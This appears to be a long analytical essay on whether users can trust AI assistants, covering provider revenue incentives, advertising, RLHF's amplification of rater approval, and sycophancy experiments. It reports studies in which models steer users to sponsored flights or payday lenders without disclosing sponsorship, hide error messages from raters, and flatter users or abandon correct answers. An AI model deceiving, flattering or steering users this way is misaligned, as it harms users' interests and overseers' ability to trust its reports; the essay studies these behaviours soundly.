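In *AI loyalty*, Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues (2020) regard the lack of a stake as an advantage. They call a system loyal to the degree that its designers have minimised and disclosed conflicts of interest and put the user first. Such loyalty, they think, could exceed that of a doctor or lawyer, because an AI system presumably has no salary or pride to protect. They add that assistants probably shouldn't have interests of their own, even if designers could one day create them. Their ideal is therefore close to an adviser with no stake in the relationship, which Hardin would not call a trustee.

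But a human adviser's own interests can also protect the people she advises. A doctor has reasons to refuse if a hospital manager presses her to order expensive scans that her patients don't need, because she could lose her licence and her patients might not come back. An assistant without a stake has no such reasons, so whether it resists a company that wants it to push a product depends entirely on how that company, or another, trained it.

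### Memory, long tasks and companions

Some assistants keep notes, and some can now search old conversations. This lets them recognize a returning user, which a continuing relationship requires. But it doesn't make the continuation matter to the model, just as remembering the other player's last move didn't make the points matter to Tit for Tat.

Memory may matter more for the user's side of the relationship. Someone who has spent a year explaining a business to one assistant would have to begin again with another, so leaving becomes harder. The provider can then disappoint that user with less risk of losing them. Aguirre and colleagues raise a similar worry about systems designed to make people rely more on a whole family of products.

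Agents that work for hours or weeks with little supervision come closer to having a future of their own. If the user's new firm leaves its invoicing to an agent for six months, the agent needs the user to keep its bank access open and answer its questions, and the job fails if the user shuts the agent down early. If we credit the agent with the aim of finishing, in Dennett's undemanding sense, then the user's cooperation matters to that aim, and *w* is above zero until the job is done.

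Such a stake can also work against the user. An agent that only wanted to keep its access would have a reason to say nothing if it sent a customer the wrong bill and the user was unlikely to notice.

Companion products such as Replika offer a character to talk to as a friend or partner. *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?* (Manzini, Keeling et al., 2024) notes that Replika's users have come to feel connected or committed to their companions, and that people form such bonds even when they know they are talking to a machine. For the user, this can look like the thick relationship that Hardin had in mind, with years of daily contact and a good deal at stake. The company would lose a subscription fee if the user left. The character may say that it would miss the user, but nobody has shown that anything in the model would be worse off.

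### What the provider stands to lose

The provider recognises the user by their account, plans on further dealings, and loses money if the user leaves. Its total stake is large. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) gives figures from OpenAI of more than 900 million weekly ChatGPT users and more than 50 million consumer subscribers. On those figures, roughly one user in eighteen pays. The others bring in money only if they look at advertisements or subscribe later.

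This stake could favour frankness, as an example with invented numbers shows. If the user pays £20 a month and 95% of subscribers renew each month, the company can expect 20/(1 − 0.95), or £400, from the user altogether. If being frank about the four months of savings creates a 5% chance that the user gets annoyed and cancels at once, it costs the company £20 on average. Flattery costs nothing until the business fails a year later, when there is a 54% chance (0.95¹²) that the user still subscribes. If a user who still subscribes has a probability *q* of tracing the failure to the assistant and cancelling, flattery costs the company 0.54 × £400 × *q*, or about £216*q*. Frankness costs the company less once *q* is above about 9%.

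OpenAI claims to act on the same kind of reason as Wanamaker. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), it wrote that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for. It also looks at whether they return daily, weekly or monthly. "Our goals are aligned with yours," it told users, reasoning that people whom ChatGPT really helps will want more of it and may subscribe.

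A user coming back is better evidence that the assistant helped than a click is, because the user has had time to find out whether the last answer was any good. But people also return to things that flatter them, keep them company or have become a habit. A count of daily users includes both people who open the assistant to hear that their plan is going well and people who open it to prepare invoices.

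The interests differ most clearly when the user would be better off needing the service less. Someone who takes sound advice to keep their job for another year may have no more business questions until then. A companion that helped a lonely man make friends might lose him as a customer. A good friend would be pleased in both cases, but a company that judged its product only by how many people return would count both as failures.

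Advertising adds a third party with its own interests. *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (Schneier on Security, 2026), by the security writer Bruce Schneier and a data scientist, traces its arrival in AI products. Perplexity, an AI search company, began testing ads in 2024, Microsoft followed with its assistant Copilot, and in January 2026 OpenAI announced a test in the free version of ChatGPT. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, had once called the combination of advertising and AI "unsettling".

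A sponsor can change the calculation. If a business lender pays the company £30 whenever an assistant's encouragement leads somebody to take out a loan, being frank about the plan then costs the company £50 and is more profitable only if *q* is above about 23%.

OpenAI promised in January 2026 that advertisements would not influence ChatGPT's answers and that it would label them and keep them separate. It also said that it does not optimise for time spent and puts users' trust before revenue. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* says that the advertisements help pay for the free version and for Go, a low-cost plan. People can avoid them by buying a more expensive plan or, on the free version, by accepting fewer messages a day.

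According to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026), Google shows ads to everyone by default in AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, while Anthropic has said its assistant Claude will stay ad-free.

Aguirre and colleagues argue that conflicts are likely when revenue depends on what the assistant does, and that they go away when revenue depends only on people using it, as with a subscription or an assistant that comes with a phone. This rule fits commissions well but is less convincing for companions, because a company that earns money from use still gains from holding people's attention. The researchers also worry that loyal assistants might go mainly to those who can pay, and OpenAI's pricing already works this way for advertising.

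### How the provider's interest reaches the model

A company's interest in revenue can shape its model even if the model doesn't pursue money. The company chooses what raters should look for, which user signals become part of the reward, and which of several trained versions to release. If it releases the version that brings the most people back, it selects for whatever behavior brings them back. Revenue need not be part of the reward, and the model need not represent it. Similarly, the CoinRun agent never represented its designers' wishes, but their choice of levels shaped where it ran.

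The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI’s New Business Model* points out that, without access to the training data or later adjustments, users cannot check whether a company has tilted its model's answers slightly towards a product. Testing the model's ability may not reveal much either. In an early study, *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), researchers instructed chatbots to work personalised advertisements into their replies, and performance on certain standard tests fell by only about 2%.

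The other route is through instructions. Companies usually put a text called the system prompt before each conversation and give the model descriptions of the tools it can use. Free Systems' *The Quiet Bundling* tested how much this context matters by asking Claude Opus 4.6 to write programs that call some company's AI model. One condition described OpenAI's software kit as faster and better documented than Anthropic's.

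| Claude Opus 4.6, told that a rival was better | Inside Anthropic's coding tool | Called directly, without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Uses Anthropic's software kit | 88% | 16% |
| Appoints Claude as judge when designing an evaluation | 92% | 7% |

The model was the same in both columns. In one run inside the tool, its written reasoning referred to a description of when to use Anthropic's kit. That description was only a rule for activating a feature, so a company's interest can apparently reach a user's program without anyone telling the model to favour the company. The researchers had no such trace for the choice of judge, so their explanation of that choice is more of a guess.

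Some of the bias towards providers seems to come from the models themselves. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (2026) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash in two coding tools that Google had not made, and found a bias towards Google of 39 percentage points in one and 37 in the other. For OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the figures were about 7 and 10. Google may not have intended this bias, since a model trained on many examples of its maker's code would be likely to write more of it.

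These models' preferences among companies don't show that they have a stake in their makers. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), researchers told models, sometimes falsely, which model they were, and the models then preferred the company that went with the assigned name. Models told they were Kingo, an invented model, preferred Ramp AI, the equally invented company that had supposedly trained it. If a model had a stake in its maker, giving it another name would not transfer that stake to a competitor.

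Evidence on whether models favour their own company when grading is also mixed. *Value Leakage* (2026) found some favouritism in the coding agents of both Anthropic and OpenAI, but it notes that the agents may simply think their own company's models are more capable. Free Systems found no meaningful favouritism when the same two companies' agents graded code.

### When a sponsor's interest and the user's conflict

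In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 23 models act as a booking assistant. The system prompt explained that the company earned commission from certain airlines and suggested, without insisting, that the assistant give their flights priority. When a user asked for a recommendation, the assistant could offer a cheap flight or a sponsored one that cost nearly twice as much. The researchers ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of user.

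Of the 23 models, 18 recommended the more expensive flight more than half the time. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it 83% of the time, GPT-5.1 50%, Gemini 3 Pro 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus 28%. On average, models recommended it to users who seemed well off 64% of the time and to users who seemed poor 49% of the time. The researchers found no false statements about price, duration or stops. But when a model brought up a sponsored flight that the user had not asked about, it did not say the flight was sponsored about 65% of the time on average.

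Another test, closer to the business plan, involved a user in serious financial trouble who asked for advice. The system prompt encouraged the assistant to promote payday lenders, who make short, very expensive loans, when this was necessary for the user's benefit. Claude 4.5 Opus almost never did, while every other model in the test recommended the lender at least 60% of the time. The instruction allowed those models to leave the lender out, as Claude almost always did.

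If a model had a stake in the company's profit, we would expect it to favor the sponsor more when the rate went up, as a salesman on commission would. Wu and colleagues varied the commission (1%, 10% or 20%) and the user's wealth. Most models responded to the user's wealth, but they responded less consistently to the commission. The researchers caution that some models already chose the sponsor so often that they had little room to go higher. Even so, the models seem to behave more as if they were following a suggestion than as if they had a share in the profit.

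Direct instructions to serve the customer worked on many models, though often only in part. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini usually recommended the sponsored flight more often when told to consider only the customer, in many cases more than 90% of the time. Claude 4.5 Opus without extended reasoning shifted its recommendations sharply in the customer's favour even when told to consider only the company. The system prompt alone is therefore not enough to tell whose interest an assistant will serve.

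These results are limited to models from late 2025 and earlier, and the researchers used instructions alone and treated price as nearly all that mattered to a traveller. OpenAI and others say they do not let sponsors into the answer in this way, so the experiments show what models do when a company allows it. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated the tests on twelve models and reported a central estimate of 0.81 for the leaning towards the sponsor, against 0.86 in the original. It also found that a short request for a table was enough to defeat the sponsored recommendation, which is encouraging for users who already suspect a sponsor.

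Such users might still miss influence that works through questions. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) tested a simulated shopping agent that asked an invented customer a question before choosing a product. The agent chose the sponsored product in 40% of 40 cases after a neutral question, and in 70% after a question aimed at the sponsor's strengths. The aimed question left the customer worse off in 12 cases and better off in none, though every choice stayed within the customer's budget. The test was small and had no human shoppers, but an assistant backed by a lender could similarly ask our user how much capital the business needs and never ask how long the savings will last.

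### Whom the user would be trusting

Manzini and colleagues, who work at Google, separate trust in an assistant from trust in its developer. An assistant deserves trust if it is competent and its conduct fits the user's values and interests, which requires a developer with both the skill and the motives to build it that way. A developer can have one without the other. A company with good intentions might train a medical assistant on a forum where laypeople swap remedies, and the assistant would give bad advice that the company never wanted. Better engineering would correct that, but it would not correct a holiday assistant that works exactly as intended while steering people to hotels that had paid for access.

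Schneier sees a danger in confusing the model with its provider. *AI and Trust*, a talk he published on Schneier on Security in 2023, distinguishes interpersonal trust, which rests on a person's intentions, from social trust, which rests on laws and technology that make strangers predictable. You can ask a friend to take a parcel across town or pay the Post Office to do it, and both will get it there, but only the friend does it for you. He expects people to mistake AI services for friends because they converse, and he warns that some will be "double agents" that secretly work for their owners.

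Schneier's "social trust" is close to Hardin's "confidence". Hardin might be less severe than Schneier about companies, since Wanamaker had a real interest in his customers coming back, and that interest did them good. But a provider with hundreds of millions of users barely notices the loss of one. Its stake is in users as a mass, so it has reason to protect a particular person only from harms that many people would notice and blame on the company. If an assistant gives thousands of people poor career advice and each of them blames the market, the provider loses very little.

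In 2023, Schneier argued that the market would not produce trustworthy AI by itself. According to the January 2026 essay, companies now have more of a motive to be trustworthy, since those that rely on subscriptions will have to earn trust to keep their subscribers, but such businesses may not be able to stay profitable. Aguirre and colleagues had also thought that loyalty could attract customers, but not enough of them, because people have often preferred speed and low prices.

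Governments can change what a provider stands to lose. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) recounts that in 2026 the US senator Edward Markey questioned seven AI companies about advertising and introduced a bill to ban it in chatbots for minors. In Hardin's terms, such a ban would produce confidence more than trust, because it would bring enforcement. Its effect on users would also depend on how companies responded. The paper models a platform that can redesign its plans when a law limits advertising, and a platform that earns less from its free users may give them a worse assistant.

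## Does training for approval serve what users say they want or what is good for them?

Laws and subscription prices can give a provider reasons to look after its users. But even a provider that cared only about its users would need something to train its model on, and nobody can collect a score for how well a user's life is going. Approval is easy to collect and is usually fair evidence of what is good for people. How well an assistant trained on approval serves its users depends on where that evidence is wrong and how training affects those errors.

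### Request, approval, informed preference and good

The user with the business plan asked whether the plan is good. If shown two replies, they would probably approve of the one that praises their courage. If they understood how soon four months of savings would run out, they would probably prefer to have read the criticism. What is good for the user depends on how they are living in a year or two, including whether they can pay the rent.

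Gabriel (2020), a philosopher at the AI company DeepMind, makes finer distinctions in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*. He lists six things that an AI system might follow: a person's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests, or values. Instructions and intentions together make up what this user requests. Approval is a revealed preference, since a click or a choice between answers shows what someone prefers at that moment. Values, in Gabriel's sense, cover what the system morally ought to do, including towards other people. The business plan raises few questions of that kind.

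Each of the four can differ from the others. King Midas got exactly what he asked for when everything he touched turned to gold. People approve of things that harm them because they lack information, are addicted, or give too little weight to the future. They can also approve of too much caution. Gabriel cites Amartya Sen's observation that people who have had few opportunities may come to accept having little. A user who grew up hearing that business was for other people might approve of advice not to start one, even if their plan was sound.

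Informed preference removes some of these errors but not all. Gabriel cites David Hume's view that a person can be fully informed and reason well about means while pursuing any end, including one that harms them. A user might know the odds exactly and still want to resign mainly to spite a manager. For this reason Gabriel sees a good deal to recommend a focus on people's objective interests. He thinks there is fairly wide agreement that the core of well-being includes health, security, relationships, autonomy and a sense of self-worth. But he says that nobody can observe a person's interest directly, and people who agree on the list may weigh its items very differently.

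### What the reward model learns from

A company fits its reward model to comparisons. The usual method, the Bradley-Terry model, assumes that each reply *y* has a score *r*(*y*), and that a rater picks *y* over *y*′ with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*y*′))).

Suppose raters choose a reply that agrees with a user's plan over one that corrects the user 60 percent of the time. The scores that best fit these choices differ by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The scores depend only on the choices, so they would be the same whether the user later thrived or went bankrupt.

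So a reward model of this kind learns approval, usually a paid rater's rather than the user's. Different data could change that. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) points out that a reward function can encode any of Gabriel's aims, depending on how engineers learn it. If they infer it from behaviour, it will reflect revealed preferences, and if they try to correct for people's reasoning errors, it will come closer to informed preferences. A provider could also ask raters to choose the answer that a well-informed user would want, and pay them to spend an hour checking the sales forecast. The ratings would then be better evidence of the user's interests, though they would still be a rater's judgement at the time.

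*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) distinguishes judging that something is good of its kind from preferring it all things considered. A rater comparing two replies is probably making the first kind of judgment, by asking which is clearer, more complete and more courteous. A user who is about to resign needs the reply that is better all things considered. According to the paper, people construct their preferences from their values, norms and reasons, so preferences can serve as proxies for values but should not themselves be the target of alignment. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) likewise notes that someone may click on a link without benefiting from it.

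### From 60% to 98%

A proxy that is slightly wrong might seem to do only slight harm. Whether it does depends on the penalty that engineers add to keep the model near its starting point. Let *p* be the probability that the model agrees with the user, *p*₀ its value before this stage of training, and *s* the gap between the two scores. Training with a penalty of strength *b* then looks for the *p* that maximises

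*p* · *s* − *b* [ *p* ln(*p*/*p*₀) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *p*₀)) ].

The first term is the extra reward that agreement brings. The bracket, known as the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the model has moved, and it is zero when *p* equals *p*₀. At the best *p*, the two effects of a tiny further change cancel out, which gives

*p*/(1 − *p*) = *p*₀/(1 − *p*₀) · e^(*s*/*b*).

By the same reasoning, with any number of replies, training multiplies the starting probability of each reply by e^(score/*b*) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Here *s* is ln 1.5, so training multiplies the starting odds of agreement by 1.5^(1/*b*). That factor is 1.5 when *b* is 1 and about 58 when *b* is 0.1.

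| Agreement before training | After, with *b* = 1 | After, with *b* = 0.5 | After, with *b* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 10% | 14% | 20% | 87% |
| 1% | 1.5% | 2.2% | 37% |

If a model starts out equally likely to give either reply, a strong penalty makes it reproduce the raters' split, while a weak one turns their mild preference into near-certain agreement. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, prove the same result for two replies and report that engineers typically set *b* between 0.01 and 0.1. In their example, 80% of people prefer one reply, and at 0.1 the optimal model gives it 99.9999% of the time. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains that with no penalty, the optimum is always to give the highest-scoring reply. The model in the earlier example, which went from 50% to 89%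 agreement in ten steps, had no penalty, so its agreement rate would have kept rising with more training.

These figures describe the end point of ideal training, which a real run only approaches. They also do not show that amplification is bad in itself. If raters had preferred the correction by 60 to 40, the same arithmetic would have made the assistant frank 98% of the time. Slocum and colleagues mention a set of comparisons in which raters disagreed 37% of the time, probably largely through random error. In that case, overweighting the majority works like taking a vote, so individual raters' errors cancel out. But voting does not cancel errors that raters share. If they lean towards agreeable replies, hiring more of them will give a more precise measure of that leaning, and optimising harder will amplify it.

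Training could instead make the model give each answer in proportion to the share of raters who prefer it. Slocum and colleagues do this by rewarding variety separately from closeness to the starting model, and *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) proposes a related change to the penalty. This makes sense for questions of taste or politics, where a minority view deserves to be heard. For the business plan, however, three in five users would get the flattering answer, so a solution would also have to address what the raters prefer.

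### When training increases agreement

Real models can give a vast number of replies, with many ways of agreeing and many ways of correcting. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when agreement grows in this general case. They consider requests in which the user shows a false belief, and sort the possible replies into those that endorse it and those that don't. If *p*₀ is again the starting share of agreeing replies, training changes that share by

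*p*₀ (1 − *p*₀) (*m*₁ − *m*₀) / *Z*.

Here *m*₁ is the average of e^(score/*b*) over the agreeing replies, *m*₀ is its average over the correcting ones, and *Z* is its average over all replies. Agreement therefore grows exactly when *m*₁ is larger than *m*₀. If there is one reply of each kind, agreement starts at 50% and *b* is 0.1, the change is 0.25 × 56.7/29.3, or 0.48, which raises agreement to 98%, as before.

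Training shifts a model less if it already gives the same answer almost every time, because the factor *p*₀ (1 − *p*₀) is then close to zero. If a model initially endorses the false belief in only one reply in ten thousand, training at *b* = 0.1 raises that rate to about six in a thousand. A model that starts at one in a hundred, as in the table, has much weaker protection.

The exponential in the averages *m*₁ and *m*₀ gives great weight to a few very high scores. Suppose every agreeing reply to the business plan scores 1. Most corrections are blunt and score 0, but one in twenty tactfully names the problem, proposes a cheap test, and scores 3, so corrections average only 0.15. If agreeing replies and corrections start out equally common, agreement rises to 58% with *b* at 1 but falls to 26% with *b* at 0.5, because stronger optimisation gives more weight to the few high-scoring corrections.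 A few very high-scoring flattering replies would have the opposite effect. So the raters' general leaning doesn't settle the outcome on its own. Shapira and colleagues also construct a case in which agreeing replies win nearly every comparison but have the lower average score, because a few of them score so badly.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often actual reward models favour agreement. They took factual questions and added a user's mistaken guess, for example that muscle turns into fat without exercise. For each question they generated 64 replies that supported the guess and 64 that stuck to the facts, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. The supportive replies scored higher on average on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. The researchers then had a model write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of replies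 grew, agreement with the user's error rose on the questions where supportive replies had scored higher on average and fell on the others, as the theory predicts.

The reward model therefore favoured the truth on most of the questions. But these were trivia questions, whose answers a rater can look up, and a rater can't look up whether a business plan is good. The reward models were also fairly small and public, while companies often use larger private ones. The supportive replies came from a model instructed to support the user, so their warm tone may explain some of the gap.

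Shapira and colleagues suggest two sources for the raters' leaning. A rater may find the supportive reply kinder, even without sharing the user's belief, or may hold the same belief and prefer to see it confirmed. If the second source matters, the leaning should be strongest when the person who wrote the request also judges the reply, as with thumbs-up buttons. The researchers offer this as a conjecture and did not test it. Our user wrote the plan and believes in it, and so is among the people least likely to prefer a reply that finds fault with it. But only the user knows what the plan is for, and a stranger might mark down a modest forecast that suits the user perfectly.

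### Judges who see only part of what matters

Even a rater with no leaning towards agreement can judge only what they see. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when raters see only part of what an assistant did. In its example, an assistant is installing software for a user when something fails, and it can either leave the error message in the log or hide it. The rater sees only the log. If the rater takes a clean log as a good sign, hiding the message earns the better rating, and training strengthens the habit of hiding errors.

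In their formal model, each course of events has a true value and a value that the judge would estimate from the visible part. They prove that standard RLHF, with enough comparisons, selects the conduct with the highest estimated value. They also prove that if this conduct has less true value than the best conduct, the model must be doing at least one of two things. In *deceptive inflation*, the judge overrates the model's conduct more than they would overrate the best conduct. In *overjustification*, the model gives up some true value so that the judge will stop underrating its conduct.

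If some conduct looks at least as good to a judge as the best conduct but is worth less, the judge must be overrating it more, or underrating it less, than the best conduct. Invented scores for three replies to the business plan show both cases.

| Reply | Worth to the user | Estimated by the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Short and frank | 10 | 6 |
| Full of praise | 2 | 7 |
| Frank, with six pages of supporting analysis | 8 | 8 |

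If the model could give only the first two replies, training would favour praise, which the rater overrates by 5. With the third available, training would favour the six pages. The six pages are honest and leave the user better off than praise would, but the user has to spend an evening on reading they did not need.

The theorem assumes that people choose in line with their estimates, apart from random slips, which Lang and colleagues regard as optimistic. They also show that the problem depends on what raters believe about the part they can't see. A rater who found an unusually clean log suspicious would not reward hiding errors. Raters could be equally suspicious of unqualified praise for a first business plan, although few have the time. With advice, the hidden part includes everything that happens to the user over the next year, which even the most careful rater cannot inspect.

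### A servant of approval and a servant of the good

Suppose one assistant has learned to produce what people approve of, and another has learned to produce what is good for them. In Hardin's terms, the first would encapsulate the user's approval and the second the user's interests. The first, like an assistant that serves a grader, is hard to tell from the second as long as what people approve of is also what is good for them.

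A long record of answers does little to show whether an assistant aims at the user's approval or the user's good. Suppose the user thinks the two equally likely, then asks a hundred questions that both kinds of assistant would answer alike. The odds are still even, because every answer was as likely from one as from the other. Only a question where the answer the user would approve of differs from the one that would be good for them can shift the odds. Whether to resign is such a question, and there the user is in the worst position to judge the reply. In Hardin's account, trust depends on the trusted party's reasons, and those reasons make a practical difference in just these cases. One way around this is to ask about things one already knows while pretending to believe otherwise, which is roughly what experimenters have done on a large scale.

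Shapira and colleagues found that the reward favoured truth on some questions and agreement on others, so a model trained on it could advise a user faithfully on one subject and flatter them on another.

### Wanting to be well thought of

People also want approval, and some philosophers think this makes them more trustworthy. Philip Pettit argued in *The Cunning of Trust* (1995), and again in *Trust, Reliance and the Internet* (2004), that a desire for the good opinion of others can make a trustee reliable. For Pettit, trusting someone means relying on them openly and expecting this to give them an extra reason to prove reliable. They may have that reason because they are loyal or virtuous, or just because they want esteem, which, like affection, a person can have only if others hold a certain attitude toward them.

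Relying on someone shows a belief that they are trustworthy. If a user tells a friend, "I'm counting on you to say if this is a bad idea", the friend learns that the user thinks she is honest. If she then isn't honest, she could lose the good opinion of the user and of anyone else who heard. Pettit describes this as a kind of bootstrapping, because the user makes the friend more likely to be honest by taking the risk of relying on her.

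Wanting the user's esteem gives a friend reason to be honest if the user can later find out whether she was, can connect the outcome to her advice, and still matters to her by then. The user can revise their opinion of the friend for years. But users give a thumbs-up to a single answer on the spot, and an adviser who wanted only that would earn it most easily by flattery.

To explain where the desire comes from, Pettit quotes Adam Smith's claim that nature gave people "an original desire to please, and an original aversion to offend". This describes a flatterer just as well as a friend, a problem Smith recognized. He added that this desire alone would not have made people fit for society, so nature also gave them a desire to be what others *ought* to approve of.

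Asking users to judge advice again later could change what training favours. As an invented example, suppose a company asked again after a year, when a share *q* of users had discovered whether the advice was sound, and those users preferred the frank reply by 90 to 10, a gap of ln 9, or about 2.2. If the company simply added this to the first verdict, agreement would be ahead by 0.41 − 2.2*q*, and frankness would win once *q* passed about 18%. With *b* at 0.1 and an even start, the model would agree with the user 87% of the time if *q* were 10%, but only 7% of the time if *q* were 30%. Amplification can therefore also work for the user if the judgement comes late enough.

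Pettit himself doubts that the desire for esteem can support trust between strangers who meet only online. He writes that everyone there wears the ring of Gyges, which in Plato makes its wearer invisible. In RLHF the user is usually invisible to the rater as well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Trust* also reports the philosopher Victoria McGeer's objection that trust based on esteem-seeking isn't dependable, because trustees may see it as a cunning attempt to manage them. Whether or not an assistant could take offence at this, an agent that behaves well to win a good opinion has no reason to keep doing so when there is an easier way to win it.

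### Taking users at their word

There is still a strong case for approval. The user has been thinking about this plan for weeks and knows things it leaves out, such as that their partner has a good salary, that their job is making them ill, or that a cousin has promised to be the first customer. An assistant that decided from twenty pages that resigning was bad for the user would often be wrong. A rater judging what is good for the user would be no better informed.

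Users should be free to decide how to live even when they are mistaken. John Stuart Mill, whose harm principle Gabriel cites, held that people should be free to act as they wish unless they would harm someone else. Overriding a competent adult's choice for that person's own benefit is paternalism, and it reduces their autonomy, which Gabriel lists among the things that make a life go well. In practice, the provider would decide what counts as the user's good, so a company with commercial interests would be applying one view of a good life to hundreds of millions of people. Compared with that, following what people approve of looks modest and rather democratic.

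These are good reasons for leaving decisions with the user, but much weaker ones for training on approval. Telling the user that the savings will last four months doesn't override their decision. Mill thought a person's own good was a reason to argue with them and try to persuade them, but not to compel them. A flattering reply, by contrast, treats the user as unable to cope with the facts and leaves them to choose without information they asked for. Respect for the user's judgement supports serving their request and their informed preference, and in the business plan case, both call for frankness.

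Raters' approval is not the same as what a user says they want. If 40% of people would rather have criticism, a model that agrees 98% of the time gives nearly all of them agreement instead. A user can ask for bluntness. The reward model scores each reply in light of the request, and raters who see that instruction may well prefer the blunt reply. This helps users who know they are at risk of flattery, but someone who believes their plan is excellent has little reason to ask.

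The objection from paternalism is stronger when the user is informed and has decided. Suppose the user has read the criticism, accepts it, and asks only for help with the resignation letter, saying they don't want to discuss the plan again. Bringing up the savings a second time might be good for them, but it would also be slightly disrespectful. Hardin's formula allows the assistant to drop the subject, because the trusted party is supposed to take the truster's interests seriously, and those include having the final say about one's own job.

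## What have experiments on sycophancy found?

An assistant is being sycophantic if it calls a user's savings ample because the user hopes they are, but it is respecting a decision if it stops mentioning the savings because the user asked it to. Researchers usually test for sycophancy by giving a model a request that reveals a belief or a wish, then checking whether the answer shifts towards it. They have also studied the people who rate answers and the people who receive flattering ones.

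### Does approval reward agreement?

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. In one task they asked for comments on a maths solution, an argument or a poem, then asked again after adding a line such as "I wrote this" or "I really dislike this". Comments on the same text became warmer when the user claimed to like it or to have written it, and harsher when the user claimed to dislike it.

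In another task, the user answered a reply with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy dropped by up to 27%, with Llama 2 affected most and GPT-4 least. The researchers also asked for analyses of famous poems while naming the wrong poet. The assistants often went along with the error, even though each had named the right poet in an earlier check.

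The poetry task rules out ignorance as the explanation, but an assistant might still repeat the wrong name because it is trying to please, because correcting the user seems beside the point of the request, or because replies in ordinary writing usually accept what the question takes for granted. These four tasks therefore measure behaviour that could come from quite different aims or from none.

Sharma and colleagues examined 15,000 comparisons from a public Anthropic dataset to find out whether raters had encouraged sycophancy. GPT-4 labelled each pair of answers on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or closer to the user's views, and the researchers fitted a statistical model to predict the raters' choices from these labels. The model was right about 71% of the time on comparisons it had not seen, roughly as good as a large reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's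 views was consistently among the best predictors, though not always the best. But no single feature changed an answer's chances of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, and raters also favoured truthful answers.

"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" (Sharma et al., 2023) compared three kinds of reply to 266 common misconceptions: a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and a persuasive endorsement of the mistake. The reward model Anthropic used for Claude 2 preferred the endorsement to the bare correction 95% of the time. It usually preferred the explained correction to the endorsement, but for the hardest misconceptions it chose the endorsement 45% of the time. Paid raters also mostly chose the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The endorsements were unusually persuasive because the researchers had picked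 each from 4,096 attempts.

So in this test, a frank reply that included reasons could compete with flattery. But our user's plan is more like the hard misconceptions than the easy ones, because no rater can look it up.

Agreement can also be correct. If the user had two years of savings and a full order book, an assistant would be right to praise the plan, and a test that counted all agreement as sycophancy would wrongly penalize it. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines sycophancy as inappropriate agreement, which means validating something that the context calls on the model to correct, qualify or resist. The Meta researchers had an AI judge classify the user's claim, using categories such as valid, invalid and contested, then score the reply from 0 for a strong challenge to 6 for explicit validation. On 299 examples,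 the judge matched the majority view of three of the researchers 92% of the time.

They applied this method to three collections of human comparisons, including the one Sharma and colleagues used (first in the table). For each pair of answers, they recorded whether people preferred the more agreeable one.

| Who compared the answers | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap in points |
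|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers judging as if they had written the request (HH-RLHF) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Real users voting on a public website (Chatbot Arena) | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Paid annotators in five countries (Community Alignment) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

Excluding ties, people chose the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time in the first two collections and 52% in the third. A 59% preference is close to the 60 to 40 split that training with a weak penalty can turn into near-certain agreement. But much of this preference was justified, because the gaps were often largest where the user was right.

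The collections differ most when the user is wrong. When users made invalid claims about morals or personal relationships, Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points and the crowd workers favoured it by 3.4, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable one. When users made unsupported claims about themselves, Community Alignment's annotators preferred the less agreeable answer by 7.7 points. A user's belief that they are a born entrepreneur could be such a claim, in which case these annotators would have penalised an assistant for confirming it.

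Shapira and colleagues had conjectured that people lean most towards agreement when they judge replies to their own requests. The figures for invalid moral claims fit this, since Chatbot Arena's voters were real users while the crowd workers only imagined being the user. The voters' preference for agreement also grew with the stakes, from 7.8 points for low-stakes claims to 16.3 for high-stakes ones, whereas the crowd workers' preference shrank. The collections also differ in other ways, including the topics people raised and the instructions they received, so the comparison is only suggestive. Because these figures describe people's preferences, they help to explain which behaviour training would strengthen, but they don't show what a trained model is pursuing.

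### Sycophancy without approval

Sharma and colleagues found that Claude 2 was already sycophantic before it was trained on approval through reinforcement learning, so they think that pretraining and the sample conversations it learned from probably contributed. Two forms of sycophancy, biased comments and going along with the user's mistakes, increased during reinforcement learning. They add that a reward model that strongly disfavoured sycophancy would have trained it out.

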